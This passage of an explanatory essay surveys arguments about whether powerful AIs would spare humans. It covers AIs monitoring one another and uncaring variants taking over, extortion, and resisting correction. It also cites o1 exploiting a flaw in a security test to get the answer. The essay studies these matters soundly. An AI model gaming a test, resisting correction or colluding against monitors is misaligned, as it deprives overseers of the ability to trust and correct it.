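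The penalty may fail if the AIs monitor one another. In the example with the larger penalty, suppose detection becomes less likely as uncaring variants replace honest monitors. Uncaring variants still die out when they are rare, but they take over if they ever exceed 20 per cent of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

A few especially generous AIs would not solve this problem. Mohseni shows that when several AIs care about humans, each would rather have another AI support them. The AIs that give the most grow more slowly, and if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls until humans are no better off than before AI, and possibly worse off.

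This result is less gloomy if people decide which AIs get copied. In the model, a *sanction* is any loss that an uncaring variant suffers, so a developer can sanction it by retiring it, and a customer by no longer using it. AI systems might then evolve more like dogs than wolves. But developers can select only for what they can detect, and they may prefer a system that makes more money. A singleton could also hold back the uncaring variants if it wanted to.

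### Whether the strong would leave the weak alone

Losing leverage would matter less if strong parties had no reason to take anything from weak ones. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett supports giving AI systems legal rights much like those that Salib and Goldstein propose. In the discussion below the essay, he accepts that humans would become easier to harm as their role in the economy shrank, but argues that AIs would also have less reason to harm them, because humans would rarely stand in their way. Hardly anyone has a reason to fight hunter-gatherers, for example, because they don't control the world's major governments. If they did, they would be a serious obstacle to other people's plans.

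Barnett considers the objection that people destroy wild animals' habitats without bearing the animals any grudge. He thinks humans would be safer than wild animals because humans can negotiate and could enhance themselves. AIs might also protect weaker minds because they may well expect to become obsolete themselves once better models arrive. That expectation makes the parallel closer than Hanson's comparison with retirees. Humans would still be unprotected if AIs agreed to protect only other machines.

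A critic replied that the AIs could demand more and more as war became less risky for them and humans had less to give, until they offered humans nothing better than a painless death. Barnett answered that such extortion would probably not leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much more productive. But the weaker side may get less even if the total grows. Suppose A's arrival doubled the value of B's planets from 100 to 200, A still had a 0.9 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A could then demand at least 170, leaving B with at most 30, compared with the 100 it had before A arrived.

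In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that Earth could still be worth taking even though the solar system is vast. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for Earth, giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's light. That fraction is equivalent to $77 out of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. The small size of the loss does not mean that Arnault would give a stranger $77, or that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight.

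Humans also could not count on buying the sunlight. They would have to use it to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make itself with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. The argument from comparative advantage depends on both trading partners continuing to exist. Europeans who wanted land in America could sometimes gain more by taking it than by trading with the people who lived there.

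Yudkowsky also doubts that AIs would be content with a little sunlight each, because a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another. Training an AI on harder problems also tends to make it more persistent. In a 2024 security test, the program that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and got it to output the answer. This shows that the model persisted at a task people had set, but it doesn't show that an AI would want all of the Sun's light.

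The disagreement between Barnett and Yudkowsky depends on whether powerful AIs would keep expanding until they needed everything within reach. If they would, Yudkowsky's argument fits, because an AI would have to make an effort to spare humans. Humans would then be at risk even if they were harmless, as hunter-gatherers in a remote forest are when someone wants the timber. Barnett's argument fits a world in which an AI would have to go out of its way to harm humans.

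### Growth, isolation and institutions

Mohseni largely agrees with Yudkowsky about growth. In a richer economy, keeping humans alive takes a smaller share of resources, but an AI that does not care about them still has no reason to give up that share. Growth does reduce how much the AI must care about humans to keep them alive. If the AI's capability rose from 1 to 100 and resources in human hands also became 100 times as productive, humans would need only a three-hundredth of the resources, and the lower bound on *α* would stay at 0.35 instead of rising to 0.98. Mohseni doubts that human needs can shrink indefinitely, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

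Suppose the disputed resources were the Sun's whole output, and humans needed only the part that reaches Earth. At a capability of 100, Mohseni's lower bound on *α* would be less than one in ten million, and it would not reach a half until capability was above a billion. Similarly, an indifferent AI could prefer to leave Earth its sunlight rather than enter a conflict in which humans would destroy just one part in two billion of its output. A very small amount of care for humans, or danger from them, might therefore save Earth, but nothing in the model would save it without either. To remain a danger, humans would also have to keep their weapons, and an AI might give up less by disarming them than by leaving Earth its sunlight.

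Mohseni accepts Barnett's argument in the case of an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans. Mutualism would end because neither side gained from the other, but humans would be no worse off than before. An AI with insatiable goals would not leave humans alone, and it could harm them without starting a war by outbidding them for land and energy.

Humans may also want more than a comfortable life, such as the ability to correct an AI. Even an AI with limited goals has a reason to resist this, because a correction might stop it from achieving those goals. Mohseni shows that such an AI will accept correction only if it cares about humans to some extent, and that it must care more when corrections are more effective.

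Institutions might protect humans even if the AI doesn't care about them. Hanson hopes law will do this, and Salib and Goldstein hope trade will. Mohseni replies, much as Grace did, that these protections last only while the AI gains from trade or while courts can impose a penalty that is large compared with what the AI produces. If the law still binds the AI after humans have lost all leverage, someone else must be enforcing it. That might be another AI, and humans would then depend on what that AI cared about. If AI remained a tool, most people would depend instead on whoever controlled it.
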